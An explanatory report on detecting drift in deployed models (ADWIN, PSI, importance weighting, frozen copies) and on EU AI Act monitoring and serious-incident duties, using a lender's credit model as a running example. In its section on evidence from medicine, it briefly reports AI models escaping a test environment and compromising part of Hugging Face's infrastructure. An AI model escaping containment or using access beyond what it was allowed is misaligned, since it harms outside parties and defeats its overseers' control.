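Random loans show the lender where it misjudges people it used to refuse. The lender also has to notice when its model gets worse at judging the people it approves. Repayment is the most direct evidence, but it arrives a year late, and everything the lender can measure sooner is indirect.

| Measure | When the lender has it | What a change in it shows |
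|---|---|---|
| Applicants' details | At once | Different people are applying, or a data field has changed |
| Predicted risks | At once | The model is giving different scores |
| Early missed payments | After about three months | More borrowers are struggling, though not all of them will default |
| Actual defaults against predicted ones | After twelve months | The predicted probabilities are wrong |
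| AUC | After twelve months | The model ranks borrowers less well |

The last three cover only applicants who got a loan.

### How fast models age

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on all the data up to a given date and tested each one on earlier and later periods. One of their three data sets contains 37,921 American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, from which the models had to predict each student's sex. The best convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns, scored about 93% on new pictures from the period they were trained on and about 79% on later years. The smallest plain network fell only from about 69% to 62%. The most accurate models declined fastest, although on average they were still more accurate than the others on later years.

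Amazon reviews gave a similar pattern, but on research abstracts most kinds of model lost about 3 points whatever their design. The researchers did not match the models for size, and none of the data resembles loan applications. Still, a high score at the conformity assessment is not evidence that a model will stay accurate for long.

The amount of history a model learns from may also matter. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) took clinical models trained at one hospital system and tested them on data from another. A model trained only on the latest year's data lost 11.5% of its performance in two years, compared with 2.64% for the method the paper proposes.

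Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried to predict how a model should change, and so update it in advance, by averaging its past versions or extrapolating from them. On tasks from news summaries to satellite images, none of these methods consistently beat using the latest version.

The best-known earlier study, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), is broader. Vela, Sharp and colleagues paired four common types of model with 32 data sets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each pair, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments with random start dates and compared the error at a later date with the error at training. Quality declined over time in 91% of the 128 pairs.

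The researchers had excluded data with abrupt changes, so sudden shocks do not explain the result. Some models worked well for a year and then failed quickly, while another type of model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases the typical error hardly grew but the worst errors got larger, which an average would hide. The 91% is not an estimate for credit models, because the researchers chose only pairs that predicted well at the start, which leaves more room for decline, and 11 of the 32 data sets are share prices.

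### A detector that watches errors

The most direct way to detect a decline is to compare recent errors with older ones, but someone has to decide how far back "recent" goes. A short window gives quick but unreliable warnings, and a long one gives slow but reliable warnings. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which adjusts the length of the window to the data. Each time an outcome arrives, the program:

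1. adds a 1 to the window if the prediction was wrong and a 0 if it was right
2. splits the window W into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁
3. calculates the error rate in each part, μ₀ and μ₁
4. signals a change if the two rates differ by more than a threshold ε
5. repeats this for other split points, and drops the older results if it finds a change

If it finds no change, it keeps everything and the window grows. The threshold is

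ε = √( (1/2m) · ln(4|W|/δ) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here |W| is the number of results in the window. The user sets δ, which limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The threshold falls as the two parts get longer, because random variation has less effect in larger samples. The |W| inside the logarithm raises the threshold slightly to allow for the many split points the program tries.

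Suppose a spam filter has been wrong about 10% of 50,000 messages, and its error rate then jumps to 16%. With δ at 0.05, ADWIN's threshold is still 12.4 percentage points after 500 more messages, so the 6-point rise does not trigger an alarm. After about 2,200 messages, which a busy email service would reach quickly, the threshold has fallen to 6 points and ADWIN signals a change.

ADWIN suits the lender much less well. To detect a rise in defaults from 4% to 5%, the threshold has to fall to one percentage point, which takes about 171,000 loans in each of two equal parts of the window, or over three years of lending per part. The formula requires so many loans because it holds for any values between 0 and 1 and doesn't account for how rare defaults are. Versions that use the observed variance need far fewer.

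An alarm is useful only if it leads to a response. The online learner in *Continuous Fair SMOTE* (Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) resets its model when ADWIN detects a rising error. This is reasonable when new outcomes arrive every minute, but a lender that reset its model would have to rebuild it from loans made a year earlier.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) compared 15 drift detection methods on eight data streams. Six streams were artificial, each with 40,000 cases and three changes at known points. The other two contained electricity prices and network traffic. After an alarm, the program retrained the model on recent data, and the researchers measured its AUC.

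The six detectors that compare windows of data, including ADWIN, each averaged 0.68 overall when combined with the better of two base models. An adaptive random forest, which combines many decision trees and replaces those that perform badly, averaged 0.83. But its lead came from the artificial streams, where it averaged 0.94. On the two real streams it averaged 0.73, while a different combination of models reached 0.88.

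The study is therefore some evidence for combining several models. It does not show which detector gives the earliest warning, because Khan and Sadaoui did not count false alarms or measure the detection delay, which Cabrera Martin and colleagues define as the time between a drift and its detection.

### How long the lender has to wait

Suppose the default rate among approved borrowers rises from 4% to 5%. The lender compares loans from before and after the change and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the power of the test). It also wants at most a 5% chance of an alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level). With default rates p₁ and p₂ and their average p̄, each period needs

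n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

loans. The result is about 6,700, or nearly seven weeks of lending. A jump from 4% to 8% would need only about 550.

The lender must then wait another twelve months for the outcomes. If the default rate rises on 1 March 2029, the lender has enough affected loans by mid-April 2029 but does not know their outcomes until mid-April 2030. By then it has made about 59,000 loans at the higher default rate, with some 590 extra defaults. At the earlier figures of €400 earned on a repaid loan and €3,600 lost on a default, these cost about €2.4 million. Even then, the test has a one-in-five chance of failing to detect the change.

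Detecting the same rise in a smaller group takes much longer. A group that makes up a tenth of borrowers receives 100 loans a week, so the lender needs about 67 weeks to collect 6,700 loans. With the year's wait, detection would take more than two years.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) calls such intervals blind periods and puts them at 12 to 36 months for credit scoring and 30 to 180 days for fraud detection.

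The lender can shorten the first part of the wait by comparing actual defaults with its model's predictions instead of with an earlier period. If the model predicts an average default rate of 4% and 5% of borrowers default, about 3,200 loans are enough to detect the difference, because only the actual rate comes from a sample. This comparison is also less likely to raise an alarm when defaults rise only because applicants have more debt. The lender should use the predicted risk it logged when it made each decision, because no version of the model had trained on that loan yet.

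Small errors remain hard to confirm. The lender's change plan requires predicted defaults to stay within 10% of actual ones. If the model predicts a default rate of 4%, the actual rate can be at most about 4.4%, and detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 15,700 loans. The plan sets aside only 10,400 test loans a year, so the lender should widen the limit or test on more loans.

Tracking early missed payments shortens the second part of the wait. Suppose 2% of borrowers normally miss two payments in their first three months, and this rises to 2.5%. Detecting the rise takes about 13,800 loans in each period, so the lender would know after roughly 27 weeks instead of 59. But this works only if the relationship between early missed payments and later defaults stays the same. A payment holiday, for example, would reduce missed payments without making borrowers better able to repay.

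### A test on inputs alone

Applicants' details arrive without any delay. The simplest way to test whether they have changed is to ask whether old and new cases differ by more than two random samples of the same population would. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, did this with chest X-rays:

1. take 200 reference images and 200 new ones
2. convert each image into a list of numerical features and measure the distance between the two groups' averages
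3. pool the 400 images and divide them at random into two groups of 200
4. measure the distance again, and repeat the random division 999 times
5. count how many of the 999 distances are at least as large as the original one

If that count is b, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000. A count of 3 gives 0.004, so a difference this large would rarely arise by chance. The test needs no diagnoses, so a hospital could run it every day. The distance approximates maximum mean discrepancy, which can detect differences in the shape of a distribution as well as in its average.

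Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the shares of cases in each category before (p_i) and after (q_i):

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i/p_i)

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. In the first example of drift, the share of heavily indebted applicants rises from 20% to 35%, which gives a PSI of about 0.12. That would prompt a closer look, although the model is still right about both groups. In the second example, only the indebted group's default rate rises, so the PSI is 0 even though the model's predictions for that group are now wrong.

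*CredWise* (2026) compared loans from 2007 to 2016 with later ones. The population stability index (PSI) for the share of available credit that borrowers were using rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, while the PSI for income stayed at 0.01 or below. The paper notes that these figures alone do not show that a model has become worse.

Badea and colleagues tested how often alarms about inputs coincide with harm. They altered X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and gave them to two existing diagnostic models. A test on the models' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, while a test on their outputs did so in 52%. They also changed the internal features only in directions that have no effect on the final step of each model. The outputs, and therefore any patient's results, stayed the same, but the feature test raised an alarm all six times.

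The size of the shift in the average predicted probability best predicted how much a change would harm the accuracy of the probabilities. Neither measure based on internal features predicted harm better than assuming that every change does average harm. The changes were artificial, and neither model had reached the accuracy the researchers required in advance, so these results may not carry over to a working hospital. They suggest monitoring a model's outputs as well as its inputs.

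Real hospital data can also drift without a fall in the model's performance. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that used images and model outputs found the change, though with a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over 14 conditions, stayed stable.

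That average could hide changes in individual conditions. When the researchers simulated a different mix of hospital sites, averaged scores moved by less than 3%, while scores for single conditions varied more. Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images in each group, the detector found a 40% increase in the proportion of men, but with 500 it found no significant change, whatever size of change they tried. A small clinic could need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

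### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods try to estimate accuracy itself before the outcomes arrive. One of them, importance weighting, applies old errors to the new mix of cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how it gives more weight to old cases of a kind that has become more common. Each old case x gets the weight

w(x) = P_now(x) / P_old(x),

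and the estimated error is the weighted average of the old errors.

Suppose the model makes wrong decisions on 15% of heavily indebted applicants and 6% of others. If 20% of applicants are heavily indebted, the overall error rate is 7.8%. When their share rises to 35%, the lender weights each old case of a heavily indebted applicant by 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 and each other old case by 0.65/0.80 = 0.81. The lender then gets an estimated error rate of 9.15% immediately instead of a year later.

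The method assumes that P(Y|X) has not changed. If rising interest rates make indebted borrowers riskier but the mix of applicants stays the same, every weight is 1 and the estimate remains 7.8%, whatever the true error rate is. The old data must also contain every kind of new applicant, since the lender can't reweight cases it never had. Data faults can also distort the estimate. If a software update starts recording monthly income in the field for yearly income, the applicants will seem to have become much poorer.

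Another approach estimates the model's error rate from its confidence. If a spam filter is 90% sure about each of 1,000 messages, it should misclassify about 100 of them. This estimate is accurate only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Drift can destroy calibration.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) corrects such estimates with a small number of true outcomes. Suppose the filter's confidence implies a 4% error rate on 10,000 new messages. Staff check 500 of them and find a 7% error rate, while the filter's confidence implied 4.5% for those 500. The corrected estimate is 4 + (7 − 4.5) = 6.5%. The lender can't get early outcomes this way, because nobody can check in March whether a borrower will default by next year.

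A third method, from *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), tries to detect only harmful changes. It creates many slightly different versions of a model, all consistent with its training data. It measures how strongly these versions disagree with the deployed model on familiar cases, and raises an alarm if the disagreement on new cases is unusually high. The versions should disagree more on unfamiliar cases because the training data leaves the right answer less certain there.

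On tissue images from other hospitals, where the model was known to do worse, the method detected the problem 89% of the time from 10 images and 99% from 50. On heart-disease records, it detected the problem only 38% of the time from 10 patients and 69% from 50, and the results varied widely between runs. The researchers also tested it on a model that predicts deaths within 14 days of hospital admission. They trained that model on records from before 2018, and it lost little or no accuracy in the following years. The method rarely raised a false alarm there, and did so less often than several standard drift tests.

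No method that uses only inputs and the model's outputs can detect a pure change in P(Y|X), the relation between borrowers' details and outcomes, because both inputs and outputs stay the same. The lender's estimates also come only from approved borrowers. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for this kind of selection and a new mix of cases together, but they too assume that P(Y|X) stays the same. These methods can warn of some problems early, but the lender still has to check defaults as they occur.

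### Too many alarms

If the lender tests 20 metrics every week at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should still expect one false alarm a week, or 52 a year. If the metrics are independent, 64% of weeks will have at least one false alarm. Staff who repeatedly investigate false alarms will probably take later alarms less seriously.

The lender could keep the chance of any false alarm in a year's 1,040 tests to 5% by running each test at a stricter significance level, about 0.00005. Detecting a rise in defaults from 4% to 5% would then take about 20,700 loans in each period instead of 6,700, or 21 weeks instead of seven. The actual increase would be somewhat smaller, because weekly tests on overlapping periods tend to give similar results.

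A better compromise is to set strict tests for the few metrics with declared limits, such as the AUC and the age gap, and to treat changes in the others as reasons to investigate. A jump in the PSI for income might lead an analyst to check the data feed, but it shouldn't trigger retraining by itself.

A lack of alarms also needs interpreting, because the tests may miss small changes. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) checked their own tests by adding artificial drift to the data. The tests responded only to larger shifts, so the researchers could not rule out smaller ones. The lender can do the same with old loans, for example by changing some repayments to defaults and seeing how large the change must be before an alarm goes off.

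### When learning hides the drift

Detecting a change is also harder when a model keeps learning, because the model may adapt before a detector reacts. If the spam filter in the earlier example learns online, its error rate might jump from 10% to 16% and return to 10% after 1,000 messages. ADWIN would never signal a change, because its threshold at that point is still 8.8 points, more than the 6-point increase.

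If a spam filter's measured error returns to normal as it learns, that is mostly good news. The same recovery is more worrying when the outcomes the system learns from are wrong. Suppose a system that controls water pressure learns from a gauge that starts reading 1 bar too high. At first, its predictions disagree with the gauge. Once it has fully learned from the faulty readings, its measured error is back to normal, but the real pressure is 1 bar lower than the system assumes. To detect the fault, the operator needs a second gauge or some other evidence that the system does not learn from.

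Learning from new cases can also damage what a model learned before. Suppose another model predicts a town's water demand as a + b × cold, where "cold" is 1 in winter and 0 in summer. It has correctly learned a = 100 and b = 40 cubic metres an hour, so it predicts 100 in summer and 140 in winter. One summer, a factory closes for several months and demand falls to 80. The model lowers a to 80 but leaves b at 40, because b has no effect on summer predictions. By winter the factory has reopened and demand is 140 again, but the model predicts 80 + 40 = 120.

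The model forgot what it had learned about winter, even though the summer data didn't contradict it, because winter and summer predictions share a parameter and each update reduced only the current error. Neural networks share far more parameters between different kinds of case, so catastrophic forgetting can be much harder to foresee. The summer error rate doesn't reveal the problem because no winter cases are arriving.

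The lender's model forgets differently because the lender retrains it from scratch on three years of outcomes, so old loans drop out of the training data on a known date. If there is a recession in 2029, the last of that year's loans drop out at the end of 2033. After that, the model may perform worse in the next recession, while its AUC on current loans looks fine.

### A frozen copy and a fixed test set

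One remedy is to keep scoring new cases with a frozen copy of the assessed version, as the lender already does. Comparing its results with the live model's separates changes in the world from changes in the model:

| Frozen copy | Live model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Steady | The world has changed and the updates are keeping up |
| Worse | Worse | The updates are not keeping up, or outcomes have become harder to predict |
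| Steady | Worse | An update has damaged the model |
| Steady | Steady | No important change in the cases now arriving |

Madaan and colleagues compared two copies of a news-summarising model, one trained in January 2012 and the other updated every month. On later news, the old copy's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 30% higher. Someone who watched only the updated copy would have missed how much the news had changed.

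If a system uses stored data, its reference copy needs that data frozen as well as the parameters. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that AI agents can become less reliable as their stored memory changes, even when their parameters stay fixed, and that well-formed replies can hide the decline.

For the lender, the comparison still depends on outcomes that arrive a year late. A faulty gauge makes the frozen copy look worse and the live model look steady, a pattern that a reader using the table would wrongly attribute to a change in the world. The comparison also can't show whether the live model has forgotten how to handle cases that no longer arrive, because neither model receives any.

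A fixed test set can reveal what an updated model has forgotten. The water company could set aside data from a few hundred winter days and test every version on them, including in July. The forgetting after k updates is the best accuracy any version has achieved on those days minus the accuracy of version k. Windmann and colleagues' robustness card uses simulated sensor faults in the same way. The system must never train on these test cases, because a good score would then show only that it had memorised them.

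A fixed test set becomes outdated when the right answers change. For example, a lender might test its model on loans from 2028, when 8% of heavily indebted borrowers defaulted. If the rate later rises to 12% and the model learns this correctly, it will seem to overestimate their risk by half on the old test. The lender could wrongly conclude that the model has forgotten what it learned earlier.

Cases whose right answers should not change make the best fixed tests. A burst pipe will still cause a sudden loss of pressure in 2035, and a higher income should not increase an applicant's predicted risk if everything else is the same. For ordinary loans, the lender could add a new test set each year and keep the old ones. A version that does worse on the 2028 loans but better on those from 2030 and 2031 has probably adapted, while one that does worse on all of them has probably been damaged. To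 test performance in a recession, the lender may have only one old set of loans, and an analyst will have to judge whether those borrowers still resemble today's applicants.

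## Who must monitor, correct and report after deployment

When a frozen copy or a fixed test set shows that a model has become worse, someone has to act on the result. The AI Act divides the work between providers, deployers and national authorities:

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Identifying foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reducing them, throughout the system's life |
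| Post-market monitoring (Articles 3(25) and 72) | Provider | Collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use, to find any need for correction |
| Monitoring of operation (Article 26(5)) | Deployer | Watching the system as the instructions describe, informing the provider, and suspending use if the system presents a risk |
| Market surveillance (Articles 74 and 79) | National authorities | Investigating systems and ordering correction or withdrawal |

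Providers use risk management to anticipate problems and post-market monitoring to find those that have occurred. In 2028 the lender might list "the model underrates a group it rarely approves" among the foreseeable risks, and monitoring should later show whether this has happened. Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate new risks that the monitoring data reveals, so the findings go back into the risk file.

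A fraud detector is not high-risk, so its provider has no duty under Article 72. But the EU's general market surveillance law covers AI systems in every risk tier (Schnurr, 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*). The provider must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

### What Article 72 requires

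The amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Relying on complaints would not be enough. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan can't know that she would have repaid it, so a lender could wrongly refuse thousands of people without receiving any useful complaints.

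The data must allow the provider to evaluate "continuous compliance" with all the requirements for high-risk systems, not only accuracy. Suppose the lender's loan officers overrode the model in 6% of cases in 2028 but only 0.2% in 2031. The model may have improved, or the officers may have stopped thinking about its scores. In the second case, human oversight has weakened, and testing the model would not reveal it.

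The provider must also analyse, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems. The lender's model might use a score from a credit bureau that retrains its own model from time to time. The lender could notice an unannounced new version by tracking the distribution of the bureau's scores.

Monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. Recital 155 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) cites systems that continue to learn after release as a reason for the duty to monitor. This suggests that an online learner needs closer monitoring than a frozen model with the same purpose. Before release, the online learner's provider could assess only the update procedure and its limits, so monitoring is the first check on the parameters that the procedure produces.

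### A template that became voluntary

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan by February 2026. The 2026 amendments replaced that requirement with one to adopt guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. From that date, providers of Annex III systems will have three months before their main duties begin, and providers of Annex I products will have eleven.

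In recital 41 of the amendments, the European Union justifies the change by saying that providers will be able to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. This is partly convincing, because systems differ in how soon their outcomes are known. A spam filter's outcomes are known within minutes and a credit model's after a year, while a water network may never have the accident its system is meant to prevent. A single form that suited all three would probably be very vague or very long.

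The drawback is that authorities may be unable to compare plans. One lender might report the AUC on its latest 10,000 loans and another the AUC on all its loans since 2028. Both could describe performance as stable even if the second lender's current model was much worse. A supervisor responsible for 40 lenders would have to work out 40 sets of definitions before it could tell which lenders to investigate.

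The Commission could get most of the benefit of both approaches by requiring a few items, which would fit on one page, and leaving the rest of the plan open. For each metric, the plan would state the period covered, the number of cases, the delay before outcomes are known, the results for each large group, and the value that triggers action.

The amendments also left an oddity in Article 72(4), which still directs providers who build monitoring into their existing systems to do so "using the template" from paragraph 3. Read literally, this makes the template binding for the providers the paragraph was meant to help and voluntary for everyone else, which the legislators almost certainly did not intend.

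### Acting without a numerical trigger

Under Article 20, a provider that considers, or "has reason to consider", that its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers. The Act does not specify how far performance must fall before a provider has to act.

"Reason to consider" requires less than proof, which matters when measurements are noisy. The lender's change plan sets a floor of 0.75 for the AUC, and the standard error on a year's test loans is about 0.014. If the lender acted only once it was 95% confident that the true AUC was below the floor, it would wait until the measured AUC fell to about 0.727. At a measured AUC of 0.745, the true AUC is already more likely than not to be below the floor, so the lender should at least start an investigation.

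The monitoring plan should settle such matters in advance, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad result. Part of the lender's plan might look like this:

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The share of missing values in any field doubles | An analyst checks the feed before the next release |
| Ranking | The AUC falls to 0.765 | The model team reports on the cause within a month |
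| Ranking | The AUC falls below 0.75 | The lender stops releases, and a named manager decides within a week whether Article 20 applies |
| Approvals | The model approves a group at less than a quarter of the average rate for four weeks | The lender compares predicted with actual defaults on the random loans |
| Human oversight | Staff override fewer than 1% of scores for three months | A second team reviews a sample of decisions |

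A provider can still choose lax triggers. An authority can challenge them, but without a harmonised standard it has no agreed figure to compare them with.

### One finding, from signal to report

Suppose the lender has approved a few refused applicants at random since January 2028, as described earlier, and has kept those loans out of the training data to use as a test. On 15 January 2030, an analyst compiles the full results for the first year. The model predicted that about 25 of the 208 recent arrivals from abroad would default, but only 10 did. By that date, the lender has refused about 20,400 recent arrivals, of whom roughly 19,400 would have repaid.

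The lender first has to rule out ordinary mistakes, such as defaults missing from the records or staff giving these borrowers smaller loans than they had asked for. The investigation takes a week and finds no such mistakes. The lender now has reason to consider that its system does not comply, so it must act immediately.

Rolling back to an earlier version would not help, because every version has made the same error. The lender could retrain the model with the random loans included and weighted, but its change plan allows only the existing objective and training code. The correction might therefore be a substantial modification, which would need a new conformity assessment before release. In the meantime, staff could decide these applications without the score. At 20 minutes each, 200 applications a week would require about two full-time staff. A provider can avoid some of this delay by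 including likely corrections in the change plan from the start.

The lender must also consider whether it has to report a serious incident. Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunctioning that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
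- serious harm to property or the environment

The third applies to the lender. EU consumer-credit law prohibits discrimination on grounds including nationality and ethnic origin, though lenders may set different conditions where objective criteria justify them. A predicted default rate of 12% is a poor justification for different conditions when the people concerned default at 5%.

The deadlines, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, depend on the kind of incident:

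| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after the provider becomes aware |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

These are maximum periods, and the provider must normally report as soon as it has established a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one. It may send an incomplete report first. A widespread infringement is, roughly, one that harms people's collective interests across several member states. If the lender sold its model to banks in five countries and all five refused recent arrivals, it might have two days to report instead of fifteen.

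Providers normally report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary of the 2026 amendments by the law firm Abreu Advogados, providers report to the Commission's AI Office instead if that office exclusively supervises their systems. The exception would generally cover a recruitment assistant whose developer also built its underlying general-purpose model.

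A provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists examples of such changes from the Commission's draft guidance, including updating components directly involved in the incident, overwriting data sets and modifying log files.

The lender's next weekly release is due on Monday 21 January, during its investigation. An authority that arrived to find the model gone would probably reject the argument that routine retraining is not part of an investigation and so falls outside the ban. The lender should save the current version, the logs and the random-loan records, and either pause the release or send an incomplete report before the release goes out. The provider of an online learner should take a snapshot and stop the updates as soon as it suspects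 an incident.

The authority learns of the error within weeks, but neither Article 20 nor Article 73 requires the lender to tell the 19,400 applicants that it wrongly refused them, so they may never find out.

### Whether slow drift is an incident

The lender's error with recent arrivals was there from the start, but discrimination can also develop gradually. Suppose the rates at which the model wrongly flags good borrowers under 30 and over 30 initially differ by 5 percentage points, and the gap grows by 0.1 points a week. It reaches the change plan's limit of 7 points after 20 weeks and 10 points after 50, though nothing that happens in any single week would ordinarily be called an incident.

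The definition also covers "malfunctioning", so the event need not be sudden. The draft guidance counts significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. The harm may also come through a human decision. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* cites the draft's example of a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment.

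A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that, under the draft, infringements are reportable only if they significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. One example is credit scoring that excludes people with names from certain regions. Slow drift can meet this test more easily than a one-off error because it may affect every member of a group for months.

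Gradual discriminatory drift should therefore count as a serious incident once it amounts to an infringement on a large scale. It is hard to say when that happens, because the lender chose the 7-point limit itself and the law doesn't define discrimination that way. A gap above or below the limit could be lawful or unlawful, depending on whether it is justified.

It is also uncertain when the lender "becomes aware" of an incident. In the case of the recent arrivals, there are at least four possible dates:

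- January 2028, when the lender could first see that the model approved none of them
- 15 January 2030, when the analyst compared the predicted and actual defaults
- 22 January, when the investigation ruled out other explanations
- some weeks later, when the lender's lawyers conclude that it has broken the law

The last date would let a provider push back the deadline by delaying legal advice. If every alarm counted as awareness, providers would have to treat dozens of false alarms a year as possible incidents. The wording supports a date in between. For deaths, Article 73(4) requires a report as soon as the provider suspects a causal link, while the general rule refers to an established link or its "reasonable likelihood". By that standard, 22 January is the most natural date, which gives a deadline of 6 February. A cautious lender would count from 15 January and report by 30 January.

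The 2028 date is more worrying for the lender because the draft's example is a system that excludes certain categories of people, and the lender could see that its system did this. Refusing everyone in a group does not prove discrimination, since the group might be too risky. But the lender would be in a much better position if it had recorded in 2028 why it was waiting for the random loans.

The reporting deadline may also run from when the deployer learns of the incident, because Article 73(2) counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The reference to the deployer might cover only cases where the deployer has to report because it can't reach the provider. If it has a wider meaning, the vendor loses a day for every day that the small bank delays telling it. The draft interprets the deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" as within 24 hours,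 which would limit the lost time.

The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft for consultation on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and was still preparing the guidance in November 2025. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticised the definition for using vague or undefined terms. The final version should include at least one example of harm that develops over months and give the date on which the reporting period begins.

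### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has relied on people to report harm for decades. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated the share of side effects that go unreported, and the median estimate was 94%. Complaints would probably reveal even less about credit models, because wrongly refused borrowers have no symptoms to alert them to the error.

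Registries, which follow everyone who has received a given implant, can find problems that individual reports miss. By 2007 Australia's national joint replacement registry had found that patients with one type of artificial hip, the ASR, needed repeat operations unusually often. A surgeon who saw two or three failures could not have known that the rate was high. But patients went on receiving the implant for years after the registry's finding, and the manufacturer, DePuy, did not recall it worldwide until August 2010.

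Report-based systems may be particularly poorly suited to AI devices. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports in the FDA's main database for about 950 such devices and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for assessing whether the devices are safe and effective.

These findings support Article 72's emphasis on active data collection and suggest that incident reports alone will miss most slow drift. They do not show that active monitoring by the provider works, because the registry was independent of the manufacturer, whereas a provider has an interest in not finding problems.

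There is little experience with AI incident reports so far. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Because the incident was sudden and had an outside victim, it is weak evidence of how providers will handle harms that only they can measure.

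### Outcomes that the provider cannot see

A provider may have no data on outcomes to monitor. Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide data but are not obliged to. Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider "where relevant", but not to send it regular figures. Schnurr notes that even a provider with few customers may know little about how those customers use its system.

The loss is greatest when each deployer is small. If the small bank makes 50 loans a week, it would take over two and a half years to make the 6,700 loans per period needed to detect a rise in defaults from 4% to 5%. Twenty such banks together would make that many in under seven weeks, but only the vendor can combine their results.

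Each bank could send the vendor a monthly table of the number of applicants, approvals and defaults in each band of predicted risk, without sharing customers' records. The vendor should check each bank's figures as well as the total. If defaults doubled at one bank out of twenty, the overall rate would rise only from 4% to 4.2%.

Article 73 does not require a provider's suppliers to help it investigate an incident, so any such duty has to come from the written agreement under Article 25(4). Schnurr recommends that these agreements require suppliers to send notice of updates and newly found risks without waiting for a request, and allow providers to request further information during an investigation. A supplier whose model continues to learn should keep reporting new risks and limitations.

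He also points out that a provider usually has no access to the logs of a model that it uses over the internet. A recruitment vendor could record every question it sent to such a model and every answer it received, but not which version of the model produced each answer. The vendor should negotiate to have a version number included in each reply.

The monitoring duty in Article 72 does not cover the "sensitive operational data" of law-enforcement authorities, which the Act defines as data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The exclusion is understandable, since a vendor should not know whom the police are looking for, but it also removes the best evidence of errors in systems whose mistakes can lead to wrongful arrests.

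The definition allows a compromise. A police force could report, for example, that 30 of 400 matches in closed cases were wrong, with totals for each ethnic group, which would rarely endanger a trial. The vendor could also supply a test that the police run themselves. If the vendor can't obtain even totals, it should not let the system learn from police data, because nobody outside the force would know what the system had learned.

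In a chain such as the hospital's four systems, each vendor sees only its own part. The vendor of the ward alarm system can track the risk scores its product receives, but only the hospital knows whether staff missed a complication. The vendors must analyse how the systems interact, so the hospital has to give them enough information to do it.

### Using a bank's existing arrangements

Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance can build the monitoring of their credit-scoring systems into existing arrangements, provided this achieves "an equivalent level of protection". As deployers, they fulfil the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) by following the same financial rules. It is unclear whether this also replaces the duty to inform the vendor, so vendors should write that duty into the contract.

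The option makes sense because a second monitoring system would duplicate much of what many banks already do. They compare predicted defaults with actual ones and have staff outside the model team check the results.

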